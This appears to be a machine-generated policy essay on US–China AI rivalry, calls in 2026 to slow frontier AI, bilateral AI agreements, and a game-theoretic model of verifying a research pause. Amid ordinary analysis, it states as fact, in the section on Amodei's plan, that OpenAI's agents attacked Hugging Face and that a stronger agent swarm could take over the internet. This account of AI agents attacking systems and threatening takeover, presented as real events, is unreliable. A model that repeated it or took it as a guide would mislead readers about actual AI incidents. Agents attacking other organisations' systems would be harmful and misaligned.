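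The researchers argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Most of their evidence consists of open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, which may be quite different. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Still, the model shows that states don't necessarily have to race just because they follow their interests.

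### Whether the rules cause the rivalry

The order of events suggests that different rules did not cause the rivalry between the United States and China, so harmonising them may not calm it. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI in 2017, and the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, ten months before China's Interim Measures took effect. Much of the difference between their rules has even older domestic causes. The Chinese government controlled online speech long before chatbots existed, and Congress had failed for years to pass general laws on technology.

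Rivalry may still explain why each government has loosened particular rules. In April 2023 China published a draft of the Interim Measures that would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required providers to take effective measures to improve truth and accuracy, and exempted unreleased research. ChatGPT had come out a few months before the draft, and Chinese officials were worried about falling behind. But they were also worried about a weak economy, which would have been a reason to relax the rules even without an American competitor.

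The Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model can't have caused Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, and American politicians began to panic about the model only a week later.

Better evidence would come from comparing rules that affect the race with rules that don't. If rivalry weakens regulation, it should weaken duties on frontier developers but not rules on, say, children's chatbots. China's rules fit that pattern, since its limits on minors' use of AI companions are binding and its frontier frameworks mostly aren't. The European Union did the opposite in 2026, when it postponed rules for hiring software and kept those for frontier models. Minutes of the meetings where officials weakened a rule would be more useful than either comparison, but governments rarely publish them.

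Mistaken beliefs about foreign rules can make the rivalry worse. An American official who thinks Chinese developers face no restrictions has a reason to oppose restrictions at home, and a Chinese official can draw the same conclusion from American speeches about deregulation.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked for the ability to slow the research, which governments don't yet have, rather than an immediate halt.

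Anthropic's chief executive went further that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels, he thinks, could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. He proposes three steps:

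1. Companies give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". It also points out that under Amodei's plan the democracies can slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China, and that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

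That limit may be tight, because in Gan's scenario the follower catches up twelve months after the leader halts. The "year or two" that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead or more. A leader that slows down without stopping could gain more time, because it stays ahead as long as it advances faster than the follower can through its own research. At equal capability, that research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed.

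In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei repeats that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He also proposes a legal limit on how soon new models can be used to improve the next ones. Parekh (2026), in a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, that the law would require 60 to 90, and that the company is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

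Like the rule that raised global risk from 80 to 87 per cent in Gan's table, this speed limit makes research rely on older models. Amodei's limit would not necessarily raise risk too, because the effect depends on the length of the delay and how quickly the rival advances. But Gan's result is a reason to combine the limit with a larger share of compute for safety, or with an agreement that covers China.

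Critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model may not bring military dominance, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy, even though the harm from an escaped system wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the plan, because it is one of the leading developers and a common speed limit would make it harder for others to catch up.

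### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, and in September their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

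The main agreement came during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The passages on the channel don't define an incident or require either side to report one.

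Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later, the new American rule on chips for data centres with Chinese customers took effect, after Beijing had warned of countermeasures. The rivalry has evidently continued alongside the talks.

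Governments agree more widely on which dangers matter. GCSP finds that many, including the American and Chinese governments, worry about much the same four as Europe's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It also finds growing support for a computing threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, for tests before release, and for reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. This is a useful start, but agreeing on a list of dangers requires very little of a government. Most of the American and Chinese measures GCSP describes are voluntary, and none limits the speed of development.

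### What a minimum common rule could cover

Two countries can share a rule on frontier models while keeping their own laws on everything else. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a 2024 paper from Oxford, offers four criteria for deciding which rules to share: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape a national rule by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone, and whether systems need compatible standards. It finds a strong case for common rules on evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and overseeing companies that supply compute. The case is weaker or mixed for privacy, bias and transparency.

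By these criteria, China could keep its censorship and the United States could keep its free-speech law. A common rule might require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to test for the four shared dangers and report serious incidents. Judging by the race models, the rule would also need to cover the pace of capability research.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose a way to enforce such a minimum in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to show that its regulation meets the common standard, whether it uses licences, liability or something else. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. International aviation bodies and the group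 that monitors money laundering work in a similar way.

Certification would make a rule about where developers train models a condition for trade. That could work well on a small country hoping to attract developers with lax rules. It would hardly work on the United States or China, because other countries can't afford to stop trading with either. Both would have to join voluntarily, and certification could then stop developers from moving elsewhere. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could still race in a military programme.

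### How compute growth weakens an agreement

An agreement to pause also needs a way to catch cheating. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why detection gets harder over time even if neither side cheats.

Both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the one that waited gets 0.6. Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not base them on data.

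Suppose a side that cheats and is caught in time gets only 1.0, because the other side restarts its own programme. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). Cheating is no better than complying once *p* reaches 32 per cent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a violation.

Inspections have to detect a violation before the follower catches up, which takes twelve months at the start. For a 32 per cent chance of doing so, they must take no more than 31 months on average to detect an ongoing violation. If the follower could catch up in six months, inspections would have to work twice as fast for the same chance.

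Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. Faster detection costs more, and at the assumed price, the countries can afford enough monitoring only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

The United States and China both keep installing chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster from the same starting point.

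| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.9 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes an American–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, which would have to last more than three times longer than 18.9 months.

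Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement ends earlier, at month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes complying safer and so more valuable.

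A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the assumed price. This gives some support to Amodei's wish to keep export controls during negotiations, since a rival with fewer chips needs longer to break out. It also gives China a reason to ask for chips in return for signing.

These dates are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance in a cyberattack or a war.

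An agreement could also limit new chips. If neither country added compute during the pause, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count data centres than to judge what researchers are doing inside them. But companies have committed enormous sums to data centres and need the chips to serve customers, so a freeze would be much more expensive than a pause in research.

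Inspectors who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. In the model, halving the rate of copying gives the leader almost three more months before a follower catches up. Leaks from inspections would take away some of that time, so the two countries would need ways to verify each other's computing without revealing the methods behind it.
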